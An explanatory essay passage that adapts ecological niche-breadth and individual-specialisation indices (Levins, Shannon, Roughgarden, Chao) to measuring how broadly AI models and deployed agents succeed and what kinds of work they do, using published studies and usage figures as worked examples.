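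A test that mixes domains works better, because an agent that neglects a whole domain will fail some easy tasks. But the metric measures how regularly success declines with difficulty, so it can't show why an agent fails them. Suppose half the tasks at every difficulty are chess and half are translation. An agent that solves all the chess and none of the translation is a specialist, while one that solves a random half of each is erratic. Both have the flat curve in the second row of the table, and both get a normalised generality of zero.

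### A defence of generality

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that researchers should evaluate AI by its generality instead of its intelligence. In their view, an evaluation doesn't have to assume that a fixed set of tasks represents intelligence, or that success comes from a single hidden quality. They illustrate the first point with an engineer who builds a robot for handball and badminton because those are the sports on the list, and the robot then fails at polo.

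They first define generality as average performance over the whole environment of tasks. By this measure, Agent X, with an average of 0.50, would be more general than Agent Y, with 0.25. But they argue that an average is not enough, because two systems can have the same average even if one fails only trivial tasks and the other fails only the hardest. They therefore also define generality as the inverse of spread, following Hernández-Orallo and colleagues.

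Their formula for the spread is different, however, and this changes the result. It takes the squared distance of each difficulty from the mean difficulty of the agent's successes, weights it by the success rate at that difficulty, adds up the results and takes the square root. An agent that solves every task from difficulty 0 to 10 has a spread of 9.1 and a generality of 0.11. An agent that solves 1% of the tasks at each of these difficulties has a spread of 0.91 and a generality of 1.1. The second agent therefore counts as ten times as general as the first, although it fails 99% of the tasks. With the 2021 formula, the first agent has a spread of zero, as it should.

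Dhar and colleagues are right that the shape of the curve contains information that an average loses. But a uniformly weak agent would count as broad under their measure, as it does under Levins' index applied to scores.

### Ability levels from annotated demands

Comparing scores between domains assumes that the tests are equally hard. Agent X's 0.95 might come from an easy test and its 0.40 from a very hard one. The ADeLe method (short for annotated demand levels) addresses this by rating the tasks before it scores the system. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) sets out 18 scales that describe what a task demands. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and modelling other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a task is and how long it takes.

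Each scale starts at 0, for no demand, and has written descriptions and sample questions for every level up to "5 or above". The language model GPT-4o used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample of questions and settled on a consensus. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with theirs.

Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 language models on the questions and calculated each model's level on each scale in three steps:

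1. They kept only the questions on which no other demand was higher than the one they wanted to measure, so that a failure would probably reflect that demand.
2. They calculated the proportion of correct answers at each demand level and fitted a smooth falling curve.
3. They took the model's ability to be the level at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

For Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from Meta, this gave an ability level of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. The model answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Repeating the test's 699 hardest questions 500 times would lower that figure to below 40%, but the ability level would stay at 4.3. The levels also don't depend on which other models take the test.

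The model's 18 ability levels form its capability profile. Comparing this profile with a task's demands helps predict whether the model will succeed and explain why. For example, a system with levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities will probably fail a task that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second level is too low.

For more exact predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical model on the demand ratings and a measure of how easy each answer was to guess. They measured how often it gave a randomly chosen success a higher probability of success than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.50. The model scored 0.84 on familiar kinds of task, 0.81 on tasks not seen in training, and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. A language model trained to predict success from the text of the questions matched it on familiar tasks but scored only 0.79 on new ones. Microsoft's *ADeLe*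 reports that the predictions were about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the same demand ratings to predict the risk of failure before a model answers.

With demand ratings, a breadth index could cover kinds of task that were not in the record. An analyst could rate typical tasks from each goal category, predict the agent's chance of success at each, and count the categories in which that chance exceeds a fixed threshold. The count would estimate how broadly the agent can succeed, without requiring a full test in every category.

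The calculation should count goals rather than abilities, because most goals need several abilities at once. Suppose an agent has four goal categories within its instructions, and two of them demand more logical reasoning than it has. Improving its reasoning could increase its breadth from two categories to four, while improving an ability that is already sufficient for all four would add nothing. The 18 scales also overlap. For example, ratings for forming concepts correlate above 0.8 with some other ratings, so an effective number calculated over the scales would partly count the same ability twice.

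The current battery is of limited use for measuring agents. It contains only text, few of its questions require interaction or changing plans, and only about 300 could be used to measure modelling of other minds. For example, an office assistant may understand every step of a travel booking but still fail when the website changes halfway through.

### Do AI models trade height for width?

The 15 profiles don't show the biological trade-off between generations: models with the highest peaks didn't do worse elsewhere. OpenAI's o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, while the much older Babbage-002 answered only 10%. The newest models generally had the highest abilities, though Microsoft notes that newer models don't outperform older ones on every ability. More computing and better training can raise a model's scores in many domains at once, much as better hearts and gills can raise one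 fish species' whole curve above another's.

Models of different sizes show some signs of specialisation. Zhou and colleagues tested four small models distilled from (trained to imitate) the larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The one with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) answered 70% of the questions correctly, compared with 68% for Llama-3.1-405B, which has about thirty times as many parameters. Reasoning models did particularly well on logic and on identifying relevant information, while very large models did better on knowledge. A small model can therefore be strong in reasoning and weaker in knowledge, but this doesn't show that the gain in reasoning caused the weakness, since small models store less knowledge anyway.

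A proper test would hold resources constant. Researchers could further train identical copies of one model, each in a different domain with the same amount of computing, and then test every copy in every domain. Losses outside the trained domain would be evidence of a trade-off. The virus study suggests that the tests should span a wide range, including easy tasks and unusual domains, because the losses might occur in areas that ordinary benchmarks don't cover.

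Newer models have surpassed the 15 in this comparison, so it can't establish whether today's models face a trade-off between peak performance and breadth. It does show that the two can increase together. An exceptional mathematics score is therefore not evidence that a model is narrow, nor are similar scores across domains evidence that it is general.

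## Does the breadth belong to the model, to one running agent, or to its users?

A capability profile describes a model and applies to every copy of it. An activity log may come from a single running copy, with its own instructions, tools and user, or from thousands of copies pooled together. The profile, the single-copy log and the pooled log can give very different breadths. Ecologists faced the same problem when they recorded what individual animals eat as well as what the species eats.

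### Broad populations of narrow individuals

*Measuring Individual-Level Resource Specialization* (Bolnick, Yang and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of *Nucella melones*, a seashore snail. One population ate 21 kinds of prey, but no individual ate more than five, and snails often ignored prey that their neighbours preferred. Pooling their meals would make every snail look like a generalist.

Other broad populations consist of broad individuals. *Trophic Position of the Species and Site Trophic State Affect Diet Niche* contrasts two shark species whose populations both have wide diets. Chemical traces in a single tiger shark differ between tissues that renew at different speeds, so each shark's own diet varies over time. The bull shark population is made up of more specialised individuals.

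*The ecological causes of individual specialisation* (Araújo, Bolnick and Layman, 2011) reports 189 species with some specialisation of this kind. It cites only eight studies that found little or none, but researchers probably publish such results less often, so the true frequency is unknown.

The ecologist Joan Roughgarden proposed in 1972 to split a population's total niche width (TNW) into a within-individual component (WIC) and a between-individual component (BIC):

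TNW = WIC + BIC

Suppose one lizard eats insects 2 and 4 mm long and another eats insects 8 and 10 mm long. The variance within each diet is 1, so WIC is 1. The average prey sizes are 3 and 9 mm, and the variance of these averages is 9, so BIC is 9. TNW is the variance of all four insects together, which is 10. The ratio WIC/TNW is therefore 0.1, so both lizards are strong specialists compared with their population. *The Ecology of Individuals* (Bolnick, Svanbäck and colleagues, 2003) reports that differences between individuals make up 1.4% of TNW in one population of the lizard *Anolis shrevei* and 49% in the finches of Cocos Island.

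Variance requires a scale such as prey size, and most goals have no natural order. Roughgarden's later version replaces variance with Shannon's index, so it works on categories. If P is a category's share of the whole population's activity, and w is one individual's share of that activity, then:

- TNW = −Σ P ln P, the Shannon index of the pooled record
- WIC = Σ w × H′, the weighted average of the individuals' own Shannon indices
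- BIC = TNW − WIC

Taking e to the power of each component turns the sum into a product, so the pooled effective number of goals equals the effective number per individual times an effective number of distinct individuals. Distinct individuals here are equally active and have no goals in common.

The Shannon version of WIC/TNW is a ratio of logarithms, so it must be converted to effective numbers before it can be read as a percentage of breadth. Across 78 measurements, Araújo and colleagues found an average WIC/TNW of 0.66 and concluded that individuals' niches are 66% as broad as their population's. In a population with 10 effective foods, a Shannon ratio of 0.66 gives each individual 10^0.66, or about 4.6, effective foods, which is 46% of the population's breadth.

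### Ten copies of one model

Suppose a company runs ten equally busy copies of one model. The table shows four ways they could divide their work. In the second column, each copy splits its effort between two goals, and two copies share each goal.

| | One different goal each | Two goals each | All ten goals each | The same single goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled effective number of goals | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
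| Effective number per copy | 1 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Effective number of distinct copies | 10 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| WIC/TNW | 0 | 0.30 | 1 | Undefined |
| Average similarity to the population (IS) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |

The pooled number is 10 in each of the first three columns, so we can't use it to tell ten specialists from ten generalists. The per-copy number is 1 for the specialists and 10 for the generalists.

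Neither number measures the model's capability, because a copy that pursues one goal could pursue the other nine if its owner changed its instructions and tools.

The per-copy number is the right one for deciding what a single process may do, because an attacker who took over a copy would control every kind of work that copy does. An owner handing out passwords should also check each copy's permissions, since a copy may have access to far more than it uses.

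The deployed population is the right level for studying effects on society. If the ten goals were ten occupations, the company's copies would affect all ten even if each copy worked in only one. The pooled number leaves out volume, because ten million copies with the same shares of activity would also score 10. It also leaves out shared weaknesses. Differences between animals can make a population more stable, but a flaw in the model could affect all its copies at once, even if they do different jobs.

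### The population's diet as the supply

An availability-corrected index normally requires a survey of what the environment offers. Bolnick and colleagues avoid the survey by using the population's total diet as the supply. For each individual, they calculate proportional similarity (PS) with the population's shares P in place of the availability shares. IS, the last row of the table, is the average of these values. They also adapt Petraitis's likelihood measure, which they call W, to test whether an individual could have drawn its diet at random from the population's. In their simulations of more than 500,000 diet tables, IS, W and the two versions of WIC/TNW agreed closely.

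For agents, the combined log of all the copies would replace the list of requests, so IS would measure only how closely each copy matches the group. Ten copies that only process refunds would get an IS of 1, the same score as perfect generalists, because their logs match. An analyst should therefore report IS alongside the breadth of the combined log.

The indices can also disagree when some copies are much busier than others. Suppose one copy does 91% of the work, divided equally over ten goals, while nine other copies do 1% each and each pursue a different single goal. IS is only 0.19 because it counts every copy equally, and most copies are narrow. The Shannon version of WIC/TNW is 0.91 because it weights each copy by its share of the work. An owner checking processes would want IS, while someone studying how the work gets done would want WIC/TNW.

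The Shannon ratio is also sensitive to individuals that have eaten only one food. In a population of another snail, *Nucella emarginata*, 12 of 31 individuals had eaten only barnacles, and WIC/TNW was 0.58. When Bolnick and colleagues added a single item of other prey to each of those 12 diets, the ratio rose to 0.81, while IS rose only from 0.82 to 0.85.

Short records make generalists look specialised. A copy that receives tasks at random from ten equally common goals should have a PS of 1, but its expected PS after one task is 0.10, the same as for a true specialist. It rises to 0.65 after 10 tasks and 0.88 after 100. Araújo and colleagues describe a remedy that redraws each individual's items at random from the pooled record, keeping the number of items the same, and recalculates the index. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much specialisation would appear by chance.

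They illustrate the correction with E, the average dissimilarity between pairs of individuals. Two populations might both have an E of 0.7, although chance alone would produce 0.2 in one and 0.6 in the other. The adjusted value is:

(observed − chance) / (maximum − chance)

If the maximum is 0.9, the adjusted values are 0.71 and 0.33, so the first population is much more specialised.

### Tools, instructions and users

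*The Ecology of Individuals* distinguishes animals that differ in ability or preference from animals that are alike but eat different foods, for example because a dominant neighbour holds the best territory. Some ecologists would hesitate to call the second group specialists. Copies of one model usually resemble the second group, because they start with the same abilities but their owners give them different work.

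Specialisation among agents running the same model can come mainly from their prompts. In *Beyond Division of Labor*, Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) had one model play a planner, an executor and a reviewer on mathematics problems. With these roles, the three agents specialised in different parts of the work. Most of that specialisation disappeared when they replaced the role descriptions with a single prompt asking every agent for its current best answer.

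Tools impose a harder limit than instructions, because a copy without access to a booking system can't book anything, however its owner words the request. The Shannon split can separate the effect of tools from that of instructions. Suppose that in the company with ten one-goal copies, five copies have office tools and cover five goals, while the other five have programming tools and cover the rest. The pooled 10 goals then factor into 2 × 5 × 1, for two sets of tools, five copies with each set, and one goal per copy. Tools account for 30% of the total entropy, and differences between copies with the same tools account for the other 70%.

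That 70% could come from instructions, users or the copies themselves. Ecologists face a similar question, so they set aside differences due to sex, age and body type before calling an animal an individual specialist. For agents, researchers can test this directly by swapping the users of two copies while keeping everything else the same. If the pattern of work follows the users, the difference in breadth comes from them. If identical copies without memory have the same tools, instructions and users, any remaining difference should be due to chance.

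Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, studied 27,269 agents over nine days on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and humans configure them. Activity peaked during North American and European business hours. Agents can post at any hour, so this pattern suggests that people were directing many of them. One operation posted the same message 2,411 times under 136 agent names. Counting those names as 136 independent agents would treat one user's campaign as the behavior of a whole population.

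Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, followed 30,076 Moltbook agents and measured how varied each agent's output was and how much it differed from other agents' output. Both measures fell over the weeks, but some agents stayed varied. In interviews and a survey, the users of those agents reported supplying broad material and revising it when the output became repetitive. This link between users' practices and varied output is a correlation. The study also measured the meaning of texts, so an agent with one goal could still score high by writing about many subjects.

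Using different models may also increase variety. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) reports an average similarity between comments of 0.46 for personas played by a single model, 0.32 for Moltbook's agents and 0.23 for people on Reddit. But the comparison isn't controlled, because the personas all had to respond to the same Reddit posts, while Moltbook's communities grew around the agents' own interests.

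### Long memory and teams

A cabbage butterfly spends each day on the kind of flower it met first that morning, and may choose another kind the next day. An agent without long-term memory can behave similarly. If it pursues ten goals, one per day, its effective number of goals is 1 on any single day and 10 over the ten days, so a figure for one copy needs a stated period.

Long memory could make such temporary differences last. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) hypothesizes that agents with identical weights could develop a stable division of labour merely because their memories diverge, and suggests measuring it by the entropy of their roles. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) reports a stable division of labour among language-model agents, with a "lock-in" score of 0.972 when their skills were the same and 0.985 when their skills were complementary. An agent with a year of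 saved notes may also succeed at goals that a fresh copy would fail at, so testing the fresh copy would not show everything the agent can do.

Teams raise the opposite problem, because several narrow agents can work as one broad system. In *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), agents running on one model bid for the right to take the next step, and those that earned too little disappeared. On a financial research test, teams whose agents each had one of four tools averaged 52.5%, compared with 45% for a single agent with all four. When the researchers added an agent with all four tools to the team, the number of its copies rose briefly and then fell back to one, while the specialists kept growing in number.

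Limiting each process to one tool therefore does not limit the team to one tool. If agents pass work to one another towards a shared result, it makes sense to set permissions for the team as a whole and report the individual agents separately.

Shares of activity also may not show which agent controls a team. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the reviewer did a narrow range of work, but its decisions affected everything the team did. It decided when to submit an answer, and often withheld it. When the researchers kept the roles but forced a submission every round, one model's teams corrected 61% of their failed first answers, up from 20%.

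### Specialisation scores in machine learning

Li (2026), in *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations*, uses a score that is simply one minus the normalised Shannon index:

SI = 1 − H′ / ln R

R is the number of "regimes", such as rising, falling, sideways and volatile markets. An SI of 0 means a learner is equally attached to all regimes, and an SI of 1 means it is attached to only one.

Eight identical learners made predictions in six domains, including cryptocurrency prices, weather and traffic. In each of 500 rounds, the environment set the regime and every learner chose one of five prediction methods. Only the best performer updated its beliefs and increased its "niche affinity" for that regime. In the main experiments, learners also received a bonus in their favourite regime.

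The average SI was 0.747 with the bonus, 0.329 without it and 0.127 when learners chose methods at random. Li concludes that competition alone is enough to cause specialisation. The size of the effect is easier to see when the scores are converted to effective numbers of regimes. In the cryptocurrency data, which had four regimes, these were about 3.3 for random choice, 2.6 for competition alone and 1.3 with the bonus. Competition alone narrowed the learners, but most of the narrowing required the bonus.

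These affinities are running records of where each learner won, not of goals it chose. The environment set the regime and all eight learners had to act in it, so their activity was spread over the regimes in exactly the same way. WIC/TNW calculated from that activity would be 1, the value for a population without individual specialists.

SI also can't show whether learners specialise in different things. Li acknowledges that if one regime dominates, every learner can have a high SI for that same regime, and therefore treats the population's "effective" specialisation as zero in that case. The worked examples are also inconsistent. An appendix table gives an SI of 0.71 for affinities of 0.82, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.06, but the formula and Li's calculation elsewhere in the appendix both give 0.52.

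*The Principle of Maximum Heterogeneity Optimises Productivity in Distributed Production Systems* (2026) measures an agent's specialisation separately from the heterogeneity of the whole system. It defines an agent's specialisation as one divided by the standard deviation of its skills. Like Roughgarden's original method, this measure requires skills that have an order.

In *Emergent Specialization in Populations of Self-Supervised Collaborative Vision Experts*, Davtyan, Acuaviva and colleagues (2026) use a population measure that works on unordered categories. They trained four initially identical networks to fill in hidden parts of images from six domains, such as faces, flowers and aerial photographs, then identified the network with the lowest error on each test image. Their specialisation score is the mutual information between that network's identity and the image's domain, meaning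 how much knowing one reveals about the other, scaled from 0 to 1. Roughgarden's Shannon BIC is also a mutual information, between the individual and the resource. A second score, utilisation, measures how evenly the networks share the role of best performer.

| Population | Specialisation | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Networks that learned which other network to ask for help | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Images assigned at random | 0.01 | 1.00 |
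| Collapsed: one network best on 90% of images | 0.08 | 0.25 |

The utilisation and specialisation scores are both necessary. The random population would rank highest on utilisation alone, although its networks had no distinct specialities. Specialisation can approach 1 even when one network handles almost everything and the others have tiny niches.

These networks ended up with different abilities, unlike copies of one language model given different prompts. A single network trained on all the images located 65% of the hidden patches correctly. In the population that learned to ask for help, the best network for each image located 67% and the worst located 57%. When training changes each copy separately, testing one copy no longer shows what the others can do.

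## What can the indices show on records of real agents?

Nobody appears to have published a niche-breadth index for the goals of deployed AI agents. The closest work, such as Li's specialisation scores, describes learners in experiments. But several organisations have published figures on how agents' work divides among kinds of task, and we can use these to calculate Levins' index (B) and the Shannon effective number.

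Some of these records count the tools that developers have built for agents, some count the requests that people make, and some count the actions that agents take. A tool may go unused, and a single request may lead to one action or a hundred, so the same agents can have a different breadth in each kind of record.

### Tools built and requests received

For *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. Each tool lets an agent do one thing, such as send an email or search a database. A language model sorted the tools into 12 domains of work taken from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupational tasks. Stein gives separate figures for five domains and combines the other seven.

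| Domain | Tools | p | p² | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT systems and software | 119,685 | 0.675 | 0.4550 | 0.266 |
| Business, finance and customer service | 31,882 | 0.180 | 0.0323 | 0.308 |
| Scientific and technical research | 8,989 | 0.051 | 0.0026 | 0.151 |
| Art and culture | 6,053 | 0.034 | 0.0012 | 0.115 |
| Education and personnel | 1,857 | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 0.048 |
| Other | 8,968 | 0.051 | 0.0026 | 0.151 |
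| Sum | 177,434 | 1.000 | 0.4937 | 1.039 |

The terms in the table are rounded. B is 1/0.4937, or 2.03, and the Shannon effective number is e^1.039, or 2.83. Combining seven domains into one hides a little breadth. If the "other" tools were spread equally over the seven, B would rise by less than 0.01 and the Shannon number to 3.1.

Developers publish these tools in bundles called servers, and 84% of servers contain tools from only one domain. The collection is therefore broad even though most servers are narrow, just as the snail population has a broad diet even though each snail eats only a few kinds of prey.

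Stein also tracked downloads for 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and compared the tools with conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, in the same domains. This gives three breadths from one list of categories. (The published chatbot shares add up to 98%, so they are rescaled here, and the download figures are approximate because Stein rounds the shares.)

| Record | What it counts | Software share | Shannon number | B |
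|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools published | Tools built | 67% | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Server downloads | Tools installed | 90% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Claude.ai conversations, early 2025 | Requests received | 53% | 4.1 | 3.0 |

Downloads are much narrower than the supply of tools. If we treat the published servers as the opportunities and the downloads as their use, B′ is 0.82, because developers' downloads are even more concentrated in software than the published servers are. But downloads only measure installations, and someone may install a server and never run it, or run it thousands of times. The chatbot figures also don't show that chatbots are broader than agents, since they describe a different group of users in an earlier period.

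Errors in sorting can raise these numbers. When 14 people with postgraduate degrees checked the sorting, they agreed with the language model 78% of the time, and their agreement with one another was only fair. If a classifier were right 78% of the time and spread its errors evenly over the other 11 domains, an agent with a single goal would get a B of 1.6.

A tool's domain also reveals less when the tool has many uses. An agent can use a web browser to book a flight, file a tax return or read about whales. Such general-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads over the study period, and Stein expects tool counts to become less informative about particular sectors if the trend continues.

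Large "other" categories are a more serious problem in comparisons between platforms. Stein compiled occupational shares for several services, including Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot and the Claude API, through which programs send requests to Claude. The published shares can't establish which of these two is broader, because only five occupational groups have their own figures. The rest are combined into one group, which accounts for 60% of Copilot's usage and 18% of the API's. Counting the combined group as a single occupation group gives a B of 2.6 for Copilot and 3.0 for the API. If its usage were instead spread equally over the 18 occupational groups it contains, B would be about 18 for Copilot and 3.3 for the API. Microsoft's method makes the comparison harder still, because it assigns generic activities to several occupations at once, which flattens the distribution.

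### Actions taken

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closer to what agents actually do. It analyses 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, each a single use of a tool. Two business websites, SMEPilot (2026) and Cosmic, give the shares from Anthropic's chart:

- software engineering, 49.7%
- back-office automation, 9.1%
- marketing and copywriting, 4.4%
- sales and customer records, 4.3%
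- finance and accounting, 4.0%
- data analysis, 3.5%
- customer service, 2.2%
- e-commerce, 1.3%

The eight known shares add up to 78.5%, and their squares add up to 0.263. The other 21.5% is in categories without figures here, but we can still put limits on B. If the missing 21.5% were a single category, it would add 0.046 to the sum of squares, and B would be 3.2. If it were split among countless tiny categories, it would add almost nothing, and B would be 3.8. The Shannon number is at least 4.7, but it has no upper limit unless we know how many categories are missing. If ten categories of equal size were missing, it would be 7.8. B is therefore the more useful index when a publisher reports only the largest categories.

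The same approach works for requests. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), 17% of conversations in its chat and office-work products result in explanations, 15% in documents and reports, and 11% in guidance. No other kind of output is more common than guidance, so B is between about 8 and 16. This is higher than B for the tool calls, but the two figures are not comparable because the list of outputs has more than 30 kinds.

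A list of categories that divides one field finely can make a specialised product look broad. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) sorts about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by main purpose. Writing code accounts for 25% of sessions, fixing it for 26%, testing code and orchestrating other agents together for 5%, operating software for 17%, planning or exploring for 14%, and analysis or prose for 13%. B is 5.1 out of a possible 6, although most of these sessions are about software.

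Changes over time within one list are easier to interpret. From October 2025 to April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing code fell from 33% to 19%, while operating software rose from 14% to 21%, and data analysis and writing documents together rose from about 10% to 20%. With everything else counted as a fourth category, B rose from 3.1 to 3.6. Since people choose what to ask Claude Code, this rise mainly reflects a change in demand.

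Even a change within one product may come from work moving elsewhere. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of Claude.ai conversations. Part of the fall occurred because coding moved to Claude Code, so not all of it reflects broader use. Claude Code splits a coding job into small API calls, which Anthropic's classifier labels as distinct tasks. Coding therefore grew as a share of API traffic without making that traffic look more concentrated.

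Records of individual tools are even less direct evidence of an agent's goals. In the coding-agent traces of SyFI TraceLab, Claude's three most common tools account for 85% of its calls, and running commands accounts for about half. B calculated over the tools is about 3. An agent can run commands to fix a program, analyse sales or delete a backup, so this B measures only how broadly it uses its tools.

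### Agents without an assigned task

Usage records reflect what people want from agents. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, instead told agents that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. He ran six models three times each. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the agent's closing note from one cycle became part of its input for the next. The agents could save notes and send messages to a human operator, who replied briefly, but they could not run code.

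Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven runs, the agent planned and carried out a project. In four, it ran experiments on its own thinking, and in the other seven it developed philosophical ideas about its own nature.

| Model | Projects | Self-experiments | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
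| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One o3 agent started by reading about ant colonies, arrived at a new search algorithm, wrote a program to test it, and found four bugs by tracing through the code without running it. A Gemini agent predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator. It read its notes instead, and then redesigned the experiment to predict only the type of action.

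So in 11 of the 18 runs, the agents studied themselves. None of the lists of work domains above has a category for this. A free-choice experiment can reveal a kind of goal that usage data would miss because users rarely ask for it.

The pooled B is 2.8 out of 3, but it is 1 for three of the models, 1.8 for Sonnet and Gemini, and 3 for Grok. Three runs per model is very few, so chance alone could produce some of this consistency. If every run were a random draw from the pooled shares, a given model would follow one pattern in all three runs 13% of the time. At least three of the six models would do so only about 3% of the time, so the models probably differ. However, Szeider ran them at low temperature settings, which make a model's output less random, so three similar runs are weaker evidence of a stable preference than three independent choices would be.

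The set-up also influenced what the agents did. The prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration", and with only notes and messages available, the agents could do little besides think and write. The operator had some influence too, as when one Opus agent turned from philosophical analogies to scientific theories after the operator questioned its use of a theorem. The three patterns are styles of work more than goals, so counting each run's subject separately would give a much higher number. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

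Forced choices are easier to count. Anthropic's 2025 system card for the Claude 4 models describes tests in which Claude Opus 4 chose between two tasks at a time and tended to avoid harmful ones. The Bradley–Terry model can convert such choices into shares. If an agent picks coding over translation three times out of four, and translation over bookkeeping three times out of four, its preferences for coding, translation and bookkeeping have strengths in the ratio 9:3:1. The shares are then 0.69, 0.23 and 0.08, and B is 1.9. The method also predicts that the agent will choose coding over bookkeeping nine times out of ten, which the tester can check.

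### Two foxes

Most of the records above count actions or conversations, but neither is necessarily the right unit for statistics. Krebs's textbook chapter, *Niche Measures and Resource Preferences*, explains the problem using two foxes, one that has eaten a single hare and one that has eaten 99 mice. If we pool the 100 meals, the foxes' diet is 1% hare and B is 1.02. If we instead average the two foxes' diets, the result is 50% hare and B is 2.

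Krebs recommends the second method. The 99 mice all come from one fox, which may live beside a barn full of mice, so they are not independent evidence about foxes. The sample size for a confidence interval is therefore two, the number of foxes.

A session in which an agent edits one program 99 times is like the second fox. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample of tool calls overrepresents work that requires many steps, such as software engineering, and that it can't reliably link API calls into sessions. Counting calls instead of sessions can make B much lower. Suppose 50 of 100 sessions are coding sessions with 40 calls each, and the other 50 are split evenly among five other domains, with 4 calls each. Coding makes up 50% of the sessions but 91% of the calls, so B is 3.3 over sessions and 1.2 over calls.

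Counting messages causes a similar distortion. Anthropic reports that producing a blog post or article typically takes 13 rounds of messages in chat, while a typical Claude Code session that produces a blog post has one human prompt. An analyst counting prompts would count the same goal 13 times in one product and once in the other.

The session is usually the best unit for measuring one agent's breadth, provided each session begins with a new request. If one user runs the same script in 500 sessions, those sessions are not independent, so the analyst should average each user's sessions before combining users. Someone who wants to know where computing power goes can still count calls, but the result describes effort, and its error estimate must allow for the clustering of calls within sessions.

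### How precise is a score?

With independent units, there is a standard formula for the variance of B′:

var(B′) = (4B′⁴ / Y) × [Σ(p³/a²) − (1/B′)²]

Here Y is the number of units, such as lizards or sessions, and a is the availability share. The formula for Levins' index is the same with every a set to 1:

var(B) = (4B⁴ / Y) × [Σp³ − (1/B)²]

The square root of the variance is the standard error, and 1.96 standard errors on either side give an approximate 95% confidence interval.

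For Agent A, the office assistant that spends 70% of its tasks on software, B is 1.91 and Σp³ is 0.3474. If the shares came from 100 independent sessions, B would have a variance of 0.038 and an interval of about 1.5 to 2.3. With 20 sessions, the interval would be 1.0 to 2.8, too wide to distinguish Agent A from an agent with two equal goals. Agent B, which spreads its work evenly despite receiving mostly software requests, has a B′ of 0.17 ± 0.09 after 100 sessions, assuming the availability shares are exact.

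The formula fails when the recorded shares are equal. An agent with three sessions, one for each of three goals, gets a variance of zero, as if its B of 3 were certain. Redrawing small samples at random doesn't solve this, because a fourth goal can appear only in additional sessions.

### Goals that the log has missed

Short logs lower B, just as they lower proportional similarity, because they tend to miss rare goals and make the shares of the others look more unequal than they are. On average, the sum of squared shares in a sample is too high:

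expected sample value = Σp² + (1 − Σp²) / Y

For an agent with ten equally common goals, the true sum of squares is 0.10, which gives a B of 10. The expected sum is 0.19 after 10 sessions, which gives a B of 5.3, and 0.109 after 100 sessions, which gives 9.2. The size of this error differs between indices. After 20 sessions, Agent A's log would contain on average only 3.6 of its five goals, but the expected sum of squares would give a B of 1.8, close to the true 1.9. The plain count of goals therefore needs correction most.

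Ecologists have the same difficulty when they count the species in a forest. In 1984 the statistician Anne Chao proposed estimating how many species a survey has missed from the number it has seen only once or twice:

estimated total = S + f₁² / (2f₂)

S is the number of species seen, f₁ the number seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. Many species seen only once suggest that others remain unseen, while a survey is probably almost complete if each recorded species was seen several times.

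Suppose a log of 100 sessions, each with one goal, contains 12 goal categories, of which four appear once and two appear twice. Chao's formula gives an estimated total of 12 + 4²/(2 × 2), or 16 categories. The share of sessions whose category appears only once, here 4%, estimates the chance that the next session will bring a new category. The estimated total is best treated as a minimum, because an agent could have any number of goals too rare to appear in 100 sessions.

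The correction is sensitive to classifier errors. If two of the four categories that appear once are labelling errors, the log contains only 10 categories, with two seen once and two seen twice, and the estimate drops from 16 to 11. An analyst should therefore check rare categories by hand before using the formula.

The estimate also doesn't work on most published usage data. To protect its customers' privacy, Anthropic removes groups of actions that involve too few calls or customers, including the rare ones the formula needs. Owners of agents can use the estimate on their own logs. But it assumes a fixed set of goals, so it doesn't predict how many new goals an agent will invent next year.

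### The emodiversity dispute

Psychologists have already applied an ecological index to emotions. In *Emodiversity and the Emotional Ecosystem*, Quoidbach, Gruber and colleagues (2014) asked people how often they felt various emotions and used Shannon's index to turn the answers into a measure they called "emodiversity". In two studies with more than 37,000 respondents in total, higher emodiversity predicted better mental and physical health, including less depression and fewer visits to the doctor, even after controlling for average levels of positive and negative emotion.

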